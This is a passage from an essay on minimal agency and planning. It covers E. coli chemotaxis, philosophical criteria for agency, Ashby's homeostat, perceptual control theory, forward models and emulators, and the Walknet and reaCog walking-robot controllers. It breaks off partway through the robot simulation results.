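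Lecuit reproduces measurements in *Cellular Motility* that Howard Berg and Douglas Brown published in 1972. Berg and Brown used a microscope that automatically kept a moving cell in focus, and followed 35 cells for a total of 20 minutes in a uniform liquid. Runs lasted 0.86 seconds on average and tumbles 0.14 seconds, and the cells swam at 14.2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per second. A later study of the same strain, *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope*, followed 2,551 cells and found typical runs of 0.64 seconds and tumbles of 0.19 seconds.

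Berg and Brown also watched cells in gradients of serine and aspartate, two amino acids that attract them. Cells swimming up the gradient changed direction less often than usual, which made their runs longer. Cells swimming down it changed direction as often as they did in the uniform liquid, so their runs did not get shorter as conditions worsened.

This is enough to move the cell towards food. Suppose that the cell can swim only straight up or straight down the gradient, that each tumble picks one of the two at random, and that upward runs last 30 per cent longer, or 1.12 seconds. One upward run, one downward run and two tumbles then take 2.26 seconds, and

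drift = 14.2 × (1.12 − 0.86) / 2.26 ≈ 1.6 micrometres per second.

Real cells swim at all angles to the gradient, which roughly halves this figure. At 0.8 micrometres per second, a cell still climbs almost 3 millimetres in an hour, more than a thousand times its length. *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) describes a more realistic simulation of 100 cells that swam faster and had a well-tuned response. The simulated cells drifted up the gradient at 1.7 micrometres per second, about 8 per cent of their swimming speed.

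### Comparing now with a few seconds ago

To lengthen only the upward runs, the cell has to detect that the concentration is rising. Comparing its front with its back would not work well. In a 1972 paper that Lecuit also reproduces, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland calculated that in a typical gradient the concentrations at the two ends of a cell differ by only one part in 10,000. At a low concentration, there might be 60 molecules near one end, and chance alone makes that number vary by about 8. Berg adds that a swimming cell always absorbs more molecules in front than behind, so the comparison would show a higher concentration ahead whichever way the cell swam.

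The cell instead compares concentrations over time, using a short chain of proteins summarized in *Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming*. Receptors in the cell's membrane control an enzyme called CheA. While CheA is active, it attaches phosphate to a smaller protein, CheY, which binds to the motors and switches them to clockwise rotation, so the cell tumbles. Another protein soon removes the phosphate. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, less CheY with phosphate attached reaches the motors, and the cell swims for longer before it tumbles.

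By itself, this chain would lengthen runs wherever food was plentiful, even if the concentration had stopped rising. A slower process prevents that. One enzyme keeps adding small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which makes CheA more active. A second enzyme removes the tags, but it works well only when CheA has supplied it with phosphate. So when an attractant makes CheA less active, tags build up until CheA is as active as before. The number of tags lags a few seconds behind the concentration, so it serves as a record of the recent concentration.

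Berg describes how researchers measured the length of this memory. They fixed cells to glass by a single filament, so that the motor spun the whole cell, and released brief pulses of attractant nearby. After a pulse, the motor favoured counterclockwise rotation for about a second, then turned that way less than usual for about three seconds. In mutants without the two tagging enzymes, the second phase was missing. The two phases cancel out when the concentration is constant, so the cell's signal is roughly

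average concentration over the last second − average over the three seconds before it.

If the concentration rises steadily by 1 unit per second, the difference is 2 units, whether the cell started at 100 units or 1,000.

By the definitions used here, the cell is a reactive system with a memory. Its stored state describes the recent past, and it never predicts where a run would lead. In an experiment published in 1974, Berg and Brown used an enzyme to generate an attractant evenly throughout the liquid, so that the concentration rose everywhere at once and no direction was better than any other. The cells still made longer runs in all directions, which shows that a rising concentration lengthens a run even when swimming didn't cause the rise.

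*E. coli* therefore tries out directions by swimming in them. This works because a wrong direction usually leaves it in slightly poorer water for only about a second.

### An agent that imagines nothing

Many philosophers would deny that the cell acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard view understands action in terms of intention, though some philosophers attribute genuine agency to beings that cannot form intentions. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that starting from human intentional action makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler kinds.

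*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts with simple cases and sets three conditions for agency. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by its own norms. The paper gives examples that each fail one condition. A gas in a container has no identity of its own, because the container sets its limits. A kitten warmed by its mother benefits from the warmth but does not cause it. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body but follow no norm. A bacterium that steers according to its metabolism meets all three conditions.

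A cell makes its own boundary, so an observer does not have to decide where it ends. Its chemical reactions produce the membrane, the membrane keeps the reactions together, and each part would break down without the others. A thermostat's strip, dial and casing form one object because a factory assembled them and a householder uses them together. These parts can last for years after someone takes the thermostat apart.

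The activity condition is harder to apply. Barandiaran and colleagues compare a person who dives off a cliff with one who falls. Their paths through the air are almost the same, but the diver's own muscles changed the conditions and started the fall. A bacterium likewise changes what it meets by reversing its motors, but a thermostat also changes how the room gains heat. Being acted on from outside doesn't separate the two either, since the room's temperature bends the thermostat's strip and attractant molecules act on the cell's receptors. A better contrast is that the cell keeps running and tumbling when nothing around it changes, while a thermostat in a room at constant temperature does nothing.

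A bacterium and a thermostat differ most sharply in where their norms come from. A householder sets the thermostat to 20 degrees, and if the room freezes, the householder suffers while the thermostat is usually unharmed. A bacterium that keeps failing to find food can no longer maintain the machinery it uses to search. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly exclude from their definition of agency systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as a function that a designer has set them to optimize.

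### Does the bacterium pass its own test?

*E. coli* is a weaker example of agency than it first appears. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swam towards it, and that glycerol did not attract the cells even though they grow well on it. The cells seemed to respond to the molecules themselves, not to their nutritional value. Natural selection had already determined which molecules attracted them, much as an engineer determines a thermostat's target temperature.

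Barandiaran and colleagues add in a footnote that a subsystem acts as an external constraint if it follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the agent. Read strictly, this would exclude the swimming that Adler described. Their main definition, however, requires only that the regulation help to maintain the system. Swimming toward galactose helps to maintain a normal cell but not the mutant, although both use the same receptors and motors.

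Later findings strengthen the case for treating the bacterium as an agent. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, review evidence that metabolism also influences swimming in *E. coli*, including a study that did find attraction to glycerol. They then simulate a cell without receptors. A product of its metabolism makes it tumble, so a well-fed cell stays roughly where it is and a starving one swims off. This cell responds to its own condition but, like Adler's mutants, does not plan. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found in further simulations that basic forms of the receptor-based and metabolism-based mechanisms each fail to prolong survival in some situations when used alone, and that a simple switch between them can be enough to combine the two.

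### Candle flames and self-repairing machines

A candle flame looks like a difficult case for this account because it also sustains itself. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, the burning vapour supplies more heat, and the rising hot air draws in oxygen. Each process depends on the others, and conditions can be good or bad for the flame.

But the flame does not regulate how it interacts with its surroundings. When oxygen runs short, it shrinks. This is just the same burning with less oxygen, though it could be called adaptive because a smaller flame uses up the remaining oxygen more slowly. A bacterium, by contrast, has separate machinery that changes how it swims. The philosopher Mark Bickhard calls a flame "self-maintenant" and a bacterium "recursively self-maintenant", because the bacterium can switch between ways of keeping itself going.

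Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so a machine could qualify. Some researchers already look for agency in software. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (2025) studies patterns in simulated grids and defines self-maintenance as a pattern's ability to change its interactions with the rest of the grid to stay intact.

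A robot that swaps a worn wheel for a spare would probably not be enough, because its parts do not need one another to last. Suppose instead that every part of a machine decays within days unless the other parts rebuild it from raw materials. The machine heats a greenhouse to 20 degrees for its owner, and its own lubricant freezes at 5 degrees. Keeping the lubricant liquid would be the machine's own norm, and keeping the greenhouse warm would be the owner's, even though two identical bimetallic strips could control the two temperatures. On this account, then, agency depends on what a control loop helps to sustain, whereas Premise 1 of the argument against the thermostat concerns how a system selects its actions.

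### Larger goals and tighter loops

The biologist Michael Levin places agents on a continuum instead of looking for a dividing line. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he compares them by the size, in space and time, of the largest goals they can pursue, and calls this limit a "cognitive light cone". A bacterium's goals concern the chemistry within a few micrometres over a few seconds. A dog's goals extend further, and a person can work for something that will happen on another continent after her death. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Levin also ranks systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. A clock has to be rebuilt, a thermostat can be reset, an animal can be trained, and a person can be persuaded with reasons.

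It is not obvious how to measure the size of a goal. A thermostat in an aircraft hangar regulates a far larger space, and for far longer, than any bacterium does. Levin could limit the thermostat's goal to the one point where it senses the temperature, but a bacterium also senses only what touches it. A distant goal also need not involve imagination, since a young squirrel that has never lived through a winter still buries nuts. Ranking a bacterium below a squirrel on Levin's scale therefore doesn't settle whether either of them represents an outcome in advance.

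*Feedback is central to agency* offers another way to count the bacterium as an agent. It suggests that an agent's behaviour depends on its own consequences, in a way that moves the whole situation towards a target in many different environments. A thermostat does this, but a car that drives a memorized series of turns does not. The essay's best example is a tree, which grows less where it is shaded, replaces lost limbs and adapts its roots when its water source shifts, all without any internal search that we know of.

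The tree shows that very capable behaviour does not require planning. However, feedback is too broad as a definition of agency. A marble released anywhere in a bowl returns to the bottom, and its position determines the force that changes its position. Requiring a distinct device that creates the loop would exclude the marble from the essay's definition, but not the thermostat. Counting the bacterium as an agent but not the thermostat requires a further criterion, and self-maintenance is the most developed proposal.

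### What defenders of planning can reply

Recent writing on simple agency often uses richer language than is needed to describe the mechanism. *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?* (2025) describes cells as autonomous agents that evaluate their surroundings as "good or bad for me" and make decisions. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from self-sustaining protocells to human autonomy and argues that, with agents, actions replace events and norms replace laws. However, Nesin and Chandrankunnel (2025) report in *The need for a new perspective on decision-making in bacteria* that critics of a theory of single-cell consciousness deny that an individual bacterium makes choices.

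A defender of the planning criterion can accept everything in Berg's account and still agree with these critics, without mentioning consciousness. In *E. coli*, "evaluating" amounts to comparing two averages, and "deciding" amounts to changing how often a motor reverses. The cell can even change its own rule, as Kagan and colleagues require of an agent, because its past activity resets the sensitivity of its receptors. But it has no representation of what another run would bring. If someone rewired its motors so that attractants made it tumble more, it would fail the adaptation test much as the thermostat did, at least within its own lifetime.

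Supporters of the self-maintenance account have a good reply, which is that planning does not explain why any outcome matters to the planner. Drescher's creature values the fruit because a programmer assigned it a positive number, and eating the fruit does the creature no good unless the programmer adds a benefit too. By the standard of Barandiaran and colleagues, the creature is not an agent, however well it plans. A bacterium, by contrast, can have something at stake without imagining anything. Drescher's account explains how a system uses its values to choose, and the self-maintenance account explains where those values come from.

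Planning would still make a visible difference to behaviour. Suppose a bacterium is in a small patch of sugar, and a much richer patch lies a few millimetres away across sugar-free water. As the cell swims out of its patch, the concentration falls, its runs stay short, and it usually turns back before it has gone far. It will reach the richer patch only by luck. A planner with a map of both patches could swim straight across despite the falling concentration.

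## Thermostats wired together

The thermostat and the bacterium each depend on roughly a single control loop. A brain has billions of cells acting on one another, so several connected control loops would be a fairer comparison. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine of this kind in the 1940s. William Powers later designed a much larger one on paper, as a theory of how people and animals behave.

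### Ashby's homeostat

*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes a machine called the homeostat. It has four units, each with a magnet that can swing to either side of a central position. Each unit puts out an electric current proportional to how far its magnet has swung. This current runs through coils at the other three magnets and pushes them one way or the other. Their movement changes the currents from their own units, which push back on the first magnet.

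Each connection has two settings, one for how much of the current gets through and one for the direction of the push. Depending on the combination of settings, the magnets either return to the centre after a nudge or swing further and further out.

Ashby then gave each unit a switch with 25 positions. Each position supplies different values for the unit's connections, and Ashby took these values from a published table of random numbers. The whole machine therefore has

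25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625

possible combinations. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch starts stepping from one position to the next. It keeps stepping until the magnet comes back within its limits.

In one recorded episode, Ashby connected three of the units in a ring. A stepping switch set the connection from magnet 1 to magnet 2, Ashby set the one from 2 to 3 by hand, and the one from 3 back to 1 was fixed. He pushed magnet 1 down, and the ring pushed it back up. Then he reversed the connection from 2 to 3. The magnets moved further and further from the centre, and the switch changed the connection from 1 to 2 until the ring was stable again. The table shows whether each magnet pushed the next one in its own direction or the opposite one.

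| Connection | At first | After Ashby's reversal | After the switch has stepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | same | same | opposite |
| 2 to 3 | same | opposite | opposite |
| 3 to 1 | opposite | opposite | opposite |
| Effect on magnet 1 of pushing it down | pushes it back up | pushes it further down | pushes it back up |

The ring opposes a push if an odd number of its connections reverse the push's direction, and adds to the push if the number is even. No single connection is stable or unstable by itself, so the ring's stability or instability is a simple case of weak emergence.

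Ashby's reversal is the same kind of fault as the rewired heater, but the homeostat recovers from it. Ashby compares the fault to an automatic pilot connected to the aircraft's controls the wrong way round. An ordinary autopilot would keep making every roll worse. A homeostat would make the roll worse only until its switches began to step, and would level the aircraft once they reached a suitable position. The homeostat therefore passes Kenton and colleagues' test, which the thermostat failed, because it changes its policy when its actions have different effects.

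The homeostat does this without any imagination. In another recording, a single unit acted on itself through one switch. Ashby reversed the connection, and the first new position of the switch happened to work. He reversed it again, and this time three positions failed before the fourth worked. The second reversal had restored the original wiring, so the switch's starting position would have worked too, but the homeostat keeps no record of what has worked before. In Ashby's definition of trial and error, each new trial is no better than the last, "only different".

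In each of those failures, a real magnet swung out of bounds. A homeostat flying an aircraft would likewise test a bad setting by rolling the aircraft further, and it might crash before it found a good one. A planner could try the same settings on a simulated aircraft, where a bad setting would only waste time.

Blind trials also quickly become impractical as more things have to be right at once. A connection that only needs the right direction takes two tries on average. If 20 connections all needed the right direction at once, about one combination in a million would work, and at one try per second the search would take around twelve days.

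### Loops that set other loops

Each magnet in the homeostat has a fixed reference position, the centre. *The Control of Perception* (Powers, 1973) instead arranges control loops in levels, where the output of a higher loop becomes the reference value for the loops below it. Its main example is a person who uses a stick to keep a spot of light on a target. The top loop compares the spot with the target and sets the reference position for the stick. The stick loop sets the reference muscle tension, and a third loop produces that tension.

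Steering a car works in much the same way. Each loop subtracts what it perceives, *p*, from its reference value, *r*, and multiplies the error by a constant:

output = *k* × (*r* − *p*).

Suppose that a gust pushes the car half a metre to the right of where the driver wants it.

1. The lane loop has an error of 0.5 metres. If *k* is 10 degrees per metre, its output is 5 degrees to the left, which becomes the reference value for the angle of the steering wheel.
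2. The wheel is still straight, so the wheel loop has an error of 5 degrees. If *k* is 2 newtons per degree, it sets a wanted pull of 10 newtons.
3. The muscle loop compares this with the pull that sensors in the arms register, and increases the signal to the muscles until the two nearly match.

As the wheel turns, the error in the wheel loop shrinks and the arms pull less. As the car moves back, the lane loop reduces the wanted angle. (A real driver also has to account for where the car is pointing, or the car would weave.) If the power steering fails, the wheel lags behind its wanted angle, so the wheel loop makes the arms pull harder. The lane loop can carry on as before.

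Powers denies that the brain commands the muscles to act, because the same muscle tension has different effects on different occasions. No list of tensions would keep a car in its lane. The perception the driver is trying to maintain does stay constant, and Powers concludes that behaviour is the control of perception. His theory is now called perceptual control theory.

Each lower loop in the hierarchy has a dial that another part of the same system turns, which a household thermostat lacks. The top loop still needs a reference value from somewhere. In *Powers of Perceptual Control*, Taylor explains that followers of the theory address this with a process called reorganization, which changes the hierarchy's connections. Sometimes the changes are random, as in the homeostat, and sometimes they follow the method of *E. coli*, which keeps moving in the same direction while conditions improve.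 Reorganization works to keep basic bodily variables within the range that allows survival. So the hierarchy, too, gets its wiring by trial and error in the world.

Such a hierarchy can perform well at some tasks. *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games Using the Same Perceptual Control* (2021) describes a program that plays the video games Breakout and Pong, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Without any training, it did at least as well as programs trained by deep reinforcement learning and came close to good human players. However, its programmers had chosen which features of the game it should perceive, while a learning program has to discover those itself.

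### Imagination by short circuit

None of these loops represents an action before taking it. Powers added a switch to make this possible. Normally, a higher loop sends a reference value down to a lower loop, the lower loop acts, and the resulting perception travels back up. In what Powers calls *imagination mode*, the switch sends the reference value straight back up in place of the perception, and a second switch disconnects the muscles. The higher loop then receives the value it sent, as though the lower loop, in Taylor's words, "had controlled perfectly". *Perceptual Control and Human Data Fusion*, an introduction to the theory with military examples, compares the two modes to a commander ordering troops to take a hill and a commander imagining what it would be like if they had taken it.

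The switch lets higher levels run while the body does something else. A driver waiting at a traffic light can imagine overtaking a lorry step by step, because each step counts as done as soon as the level above sends the signal for it.

Imagining can even surprise someone because, as Taylor points out, imagined perceptions can combine in ways the person has never encountered. Suppose someone imagines the sofa under the window and the desk beside the door. The switch supplies both positions as perceptions, but a higher loop that perceives whether there is a clear path across the room may detect that there isn't one. The person has then learned something about the plan without moving any furniture. But they learned it from the two imagined positions alone, so they still don't know whether they could get the sofa through the door.

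This limitation comes from the circuit itself. In imagination mode *p* always equals *r*, so the error in the lower loop is always zero. Suppose the lower loop is the thermostat described earlier, it is 0°C outside, and a higher loop raises the setting to 25°C to dry some laundry. The heater can hold the room at 25°C with the window closed but only 10°C with it open, yet imagination mode returns 25°C in both cases.

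This forecast is good as long as the lower loop is reliable, and people often rely on such forecasts when they plan around things they do easily. But it fails when the lower loop would miss its target, which is when a warning would be useful. The switch represents the system's goal, not what *would* happen if the system acted, so Powers's imagination mode is not yet imagination in the sense used here.

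Taylor notes that perceptions controlled in imagination easily reach their reference values, with no guarantee that the plan will work in the world. The simple switch cannot explain why someone who thinks of crossing a brook on a drinking straw can usually imagine it breaking. Taylor therefore adds a world model to the loop, between the output and the returned perception. The model simulates what the output would do, so a person can try several plans quickly and discard a bad one before acting on it. *Perceptual Control and Human Data Fusion* adds that such a model comes from experience and training, and uses the word "planning" only for testing outputs on it.

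### Predicting what the body will do

Engineers call a device that makes this kind of prediction a *forward model*. It works from cause to effect, using the present state and a command to predict the state that will result. A controller works in the other direction, from a wanted state to a command that should bring it about. The philosopher Rick Grush calls forward models *emulators*. In *An introduction to the main principles of emulation*, Grush (2002) proposes that the brain sends a copy of each motor command to an emulator of the body, which produces a mock version of the sensations the movement will cause.

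Grush's argument starts from fast movements, where an emulator would be useful even to someone who never daydreams. People correct fast reaching movements before feedback from their eyes and limbs arrives. Neither a pure feedback loop nor a movement fixed entirely in advance would allow this. An emulator inside the brain can respond sooner than the arm does, so the controller can use the emulator's predictions until the feedback arrives.

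When it does arrive, the brain has to combine it with the prediction. Grush suggests that it uses something like a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for estimating the state of a system from unreliable measurements. In its simplest form,

estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction).

Suppose the emulator predicts that the hand has moved 30 centimetres and the senses indicate 34. If *K* is 0.25, the estimate is 31. The less reliable the senses are compared with the prediction, the lower *K* should be. The estimate equals the sensory reading when *K* is 1, as in ordinary feedback control, and the emulator's prediction when *K* is 0. Grush argues that if the brain sets *K* to zero and also stops the command from reaching the muscles, the same machinery produces imagery, which the brain can use to compare possible movements before making one.

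Like Powers's model, Grush's has to disconnect both the muscles and the senses. But Grush's emulator returns a prediction, which can differ from the goal. In the laundry example, an emulator that had learned about open windows would return 10.

Grush contrasts this account with the "simulation theory" of motor imagery, which holds that imagining a movement is just running the brain's motor areas with the muscles disconnected. Brain scans show activity in many of these areas when people imagine moving. Grush accepts this evidence but argues that it supports only half of what imagery needs, because something must also turn the motor plan's commands into the sensations that make up an imagined movement.

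He illustrates the difference with people who feel a phantom limb after an amputation. Some can move the phantom at will. Those who cannot were often paralysed in that limb for some time before they lost it. Grush suggests that the emulator may have learned during the paralysis that commands to the limb have no effect, and has predicted this ever since. These patients can still plan to raise the arm, and they know what they are unable to do. With Powers's switch, they would feel the arm raised as soon as they planned to raise it. The explanation is speculative and the pattern has exceptions, but the cases show that a person can intend a movement without feeling it.

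Murphy, a robot that Bartlett Mel built in the 1980s, could use an emulator to find a route for its arm to a target. A camera recorded the three-jointed arm, the target and any obstacles on a grid of 64 by 64 units. At first Murphy searched by moving the arm itself, and often had to back out of routes that had looked promising. Grush describes how it could also run an emulator that predicted what the camera would see as the arm moved, and use the resulting images to find a route.

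Marvin Minsky reached a similar design from the study of reasoning. In *Levels of Mental Activities* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, he starts with rules of the form "if in this situation, do that" and adds a third part, "then this will probably result". A woman in the path of a car might have one rule that crossing will get her to her destination slightly earlier and another that crossing may injure her. His imaginary machine Seer uses such rules to replace its description of what it sees with a description of the predicted result. One "suppressor band" stops the senses from overwriting this description, and another stops the machine from acting. Seer can then apply more rules to the imagined situation to look several steps ahead.

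Minsky calls such a counterfeit perception a *simulus*, from "simulate" and "stimulus", and asks at which level of the system to insert it. To imagine an arch of toy blocks with a triangular top, a machine could alter thousands of points in a picture or change a single link in a description of which block rests on which. Changing the description takes far less work, and the change holds from every viewing angle. But the description leaves out detail that the picture would contain, and the machine might have to restore that detail to work out whether its hand would fit under the arch.

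Neither an emulator nor Seer's substitution is a complete planner. Minsky says Seer would need extra memory and other machinery to compare the results of different actions.

### Loops that track a target

Perceptual control theory has its strongest experimental support in tracking tasks like the one Powers analysed, in which a person moves a handle or a mouse to keep a cursor on a target. Researchers can then adjust a few numbers in a simulated loop, such as how strongly it responds to errors, until it reproduces that person's movements as closely as possible. *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* (Parker, Tyson and colleagues, 2017) found that the fitted numbers differ between people and are consistent for each person. According to *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* (2020), control models also closely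 emulate how people run to catch a fly ball and how they choose work schedules for nurses, and they can reliably tell individuals apart, at least in simple motor control.

These results are good evidence that feedback loops describe tracking well, but weaker evidence for the rest of the hierarchy, since keeping a cursor on a target is the kind of task control loops are designed for. They also do not test imagination mode, because the person's hand moves throughout.

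Feedback delays make even tracking harder to explain. *Sensorimotor control* (2016) notes that the eye's rapid jumps from one point to another end before any feedback about them arrives. When the eyes follow a fast target smoothly, they can be ahead of the visual feedback about its position. The paper infers from this that simple feedback is not enough and that some form of predictive control must be involved.

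When people track a moving target by hand, they lag behind it if it moves unpredictably but not if it repeats a regular pattern. Other researchers take this as a sign that the brain builds predictive models. Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020) propose a simpler explanation in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*. They suggest that people perceive a moving target as further along than it is, by an amount that depends on its speed, and apply ordinary feedback to this shifted position. If a target moves at 10 centimetres per second and the delay is a fifth of a second, a shift of 2 centimetres would cancel the lag.

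A shift of this kind predicts only what the target will do. Like Craik's tide predictor, it does not include the system's own possible actions. Anticipating a moving dot is therefore not enough to show that people have an emulator. It is better evidence if people correct their own movements before any feedback arrives, because the brain then seems to anticipate the effect of its own command.

Supporters make much larger claims for the theory. *To Mix or Not To Mix* (2019) credits Powers with realizing that the same process applies to all behaviour, from keeping the body warm to maintaining a relationship or a career. When the magazine The Psychologist discussed advocate Richard Marken's case for the theory, it asked whether the theory could bring about a scientific revolution or was a "radical, but ultimately hollow, idea". Powers warned readers that his theory does not predict how a particular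 person will react to a particular event.

Almost any behaviour can be described as controlling something if the theorist can choose the something afterwards. The theory's supporters have a reasonable answer, which they call the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter disturbs the quantity supposedly being controlled and checks whether the person's actions cancel the disturbance. A car's position in the lane is a good candidate if the driver steers against every gust, but not if the driver lets the car drift. The test works well for cursors and cars, which an experimenter can easily disturb. It is much harder to apply to the progress of a career, where disturbances are rare, responses take years and many other goals interfere. For the upper levels, then, the theory is mainly a proposal about how to describe behaviour.

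### What had to be put in

Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022) reports that Ashby traced the homeostat's new behaviour purely to the random resetting of its connections, not to any inborn tendency to organize itself. To make an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables stable, an engineer has to adjust at least a thousand settings correctly. If the system can reset its own connections, Ashby estimated, the engineer needs to specify only about six things. The system tries random values for its connections, and its surroundings determine which values fail.

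After building the homeostat, Ashby tied two of its magnets together with a glass fibre, a change he had not considered when designing it. The magnets became unstable, the switches stepped, and the machine settled on values that kept it stable with the fibre in place, though nobody had chosen them for that purpose. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again. Ashby (1956) argued more generally that a machine can show more design than its designer put into it, provided it can use information from its own experience.

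Yet the homeostat can use what it has gained only by acting on it. Its switch positions suit the fibre, but no part of the machine can predict what would happen if someone removed the fibre. Powers's hierarchy with the imagination switch, by contrast, can run without acting, but the switch adds no information about how the world responds. An emulator supplies that information in a form the system can use before it acts.

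An emulator does not require a new kind of part. It could be a large table of past commands and their results, or a network whose connections mirror those of the body. In Grush's example of such a network, one group of nerve cells fires faster as the elbow's angle increases. These cells excite a second group that represents the arm's angular inertia, because in a real arm the inertia increases with the angle. Each cell only reacts to the signals it receives, and the accuracy of the prediction depends on how well the connection strengths match the arm. The connections have to keep adjusting through experience, because limbs grow and muscles get stronger or weaker.

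## A walking robot that reuses its reflexes to plan

A planner needs an emulator to predict what an action would do, and something to propose actions and reject the bad ones. In *ReaCog, a Minimal Cognitive Controller Based on Recruitment of Reactive Systems*, Schilling and Cruse (2017) added both to Walknet, an older, purely reactive controller for six-legged robots. They kept Walknet's parts inside the new controller, reaCog, so we can see what the additions contribute.

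### Six legs without a central plan

Walknet is an artificial neural network based on experiments with walking stick insects. The robot it controls has six legs with three joints each, so Walknet has to set 18 joints at every moment. Six numbers are enough to specify where the body is and which way it faces. The robot can therefore hold its body in the same position with its legs in many postures, and Walknet has to select one.

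No central unit does this. *Walknet, a bio-inspired controller for hexapod walking* (Schilling, Hoinville and colleagues, 2013) describes a separate controller for each leg, with one module for the *swing* and another for the *stance*. During the swing, the leg lifts and moves forward, and during the stance, the foot stays on the ground while the leg pushes backwards, which carries the body forward. The simplest swing module has three control loops, one for each joint, which use the joint angles at the front end of the step as their reference values. An extra connection lifts the leg as it moves forward.

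Two units, one for stance and one for swing, inhibit each other so that only one movement can be active at a time. The leg switches to stance when it touches the ground and to swing when it has moved back to a certain point.

Three rules, which Cruse derived from the behaviour of stick insects, coordinate the six legs by shifting the point at which a neighbouring leg lifts off. Without them, all six might lift at once.

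- While a leg is in the air, and briefly after it lands, the leg in front of it lifts off later.
- Shortly after a leg lands, the leg in front of it and the leg opposite it lift off sooner.
- When a leg on the ground has moved back far enough, the leg behind it and the leg opposite it lift off sooner.

These rules produce regular gaits, although none of them specifies one. To see why, suppose a swing always takes 0.4 seconds. The faster the robot walks, the less time each foot spends on the ground before it reaches the rear.

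| Time on the ground | Share of time in the air | Legs in the air on average | Name of the gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 seconds | one-sixth | 1 | wave |
| 0.8 seconds | one-third | 2 | tetrapod |
| 0.4 seconds | one-half | 3 | tripod |

The rules discourage neighbouring legs on the same side from being in the air together and make opposite legs take turns. If three legs are in the air, the only arrangement that fits is the front and hind legs on one side with the middle leg on the other, which is the tripod gait. Schilling and colleagues point out that insects shift gradually from one leg pattern to another as their speed changes, rather than jumping between fixed gaits as a horse does between trot and gallop. Walknet's leg patterns also change gradually with speed.

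Researchers usually assume that insects also need nerve circuits that generate a walking rhythm on their own. *Decentralized control of insect walking* (Schilling and Cruse, 2020) challenges this assumption with a later controller that relies on sensors and reproduces a broad range of walking behaviour in a simulated robot. *neuroWalknet, a controller for hexapod walking allowing for context dependent behavior* (Schilling and Cruse, 2023) tests the same approach on reflexes within a single leg. Both controllers are reactive.

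### A body model for tight curves

On a straight path, the legs on the ground can coordinate through the body. When one leg pushes the body forward, the joints of the others bend, and their controllers continue that movement. This is not enough in a tight curve, where the inner and outer legs have to move differently. Some versions of Walknet therefore contain a body model, a network that represents the trunk and all six legs. To steer, the controller pulls the front of the model in the desired direction. The model's legs follow, and the changes in their joint angles become commands for the actual joints.

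The same network can also work in the opposite direction. *What's Next* (Schilling and Cruse, 2012) describes how it breaks the body's geometry into relations between three quantities. In a leg with one knee, for example, the line from hip to knee plus the line from knee to foot gives the line from hip to foot, and any two of these determine the third. Each quantity belongs to several such relations, so the network averages the values they give and repeats the calculation until they agree. It can find joint angles that would put the foot in a given position, or act as a forward model and find the foot's position from given joint angles.

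Walknet uses its body model only to turn a desired movement into commands, not to predict the results of possible actions. It is therefore still a reactive system, even though it contains a world model limited to its own body. Stick insects may lack such a model, since Schilling and colleagues know of no evidence that insects use one.

### Trying a step before taking it

Suppose the robot's left hind leg has moved far back and is due to lift. The left middle leg and the right hind leg have both landed unusually far forward. If the left hind leg lifts now, nothing will support the rear of the body and the robot will fall backwards. Walknet would lift the leg anyway. ReaCog does the following.

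1. A detector registers that the robot would be unstable without that leg. It responds when the leg's swing unit becomes active, before the foot leaves the ground.
2. A switch disconnects the legs and sends the motor commands to the body model. The robot stands still, and the model's joint angles replace the readings from its sensors.
3. A search network selects a behaviour that is not in use. Activity spreads through this network from the place where the trouble arose, which favours behaviours of nearby legs, and random noise influences which one wins.
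4. Walknet's ordinary modules run on the body model with the selected behaviour added. The trial covers about four seconds of walking, or three to four steps.
5. If a second detector finds that the model would become unstable, the model returns to the robot's actual posture and the search network selects a behaviour it has not yet tried.
6. If the trial ends without trouble, the switch reconnects the legs and the robot carries out the behaviour. If this fails in practice, the search starts again.

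Powers's imagination switch returns the goal as though the body had already reached it, whereas ReaCog's returns the posture that the commands would produce, so an imagined trial can fail.

Schilling and Cruse tested this on a robot in a physics simulation. The simulated robot stands in for the real body, and the forecasts come from the simpler body model, which represents only geometry.

In the run described in detail, the search network first selected a stance movement of the left hind leg. This changed nothing while the model stood still. Once the model moved forward again, the leg still had to lift, and the model became unstable. The network next selected a backward swing of the left middle leg, a movement Walknet normally uses only when it walks backwards. In the model, the foot landed further back, where it could take the weight, so the left hind leg could lift safely. After these two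 trials, the simulated robot swung its left middle leg backward in the same way and walked on.

The forecast was not exact. The right middle leg was close to lifting, and it behaved differently on the simulated robot than in the body model. The error did no harm, because the rules between the legs soon restored a regular gait. The search only had to find one unusual step, and the reflexes produced the others.

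### How often the reactive version failed

Schilling and Cruse also ran two series of 100 simulations. In the first, they picked a leg at random and made it land about 5 centimetres (a third of a normal step) too far forward. The reactive controller coped every time, and usually returned to a stable pattern after one more step.

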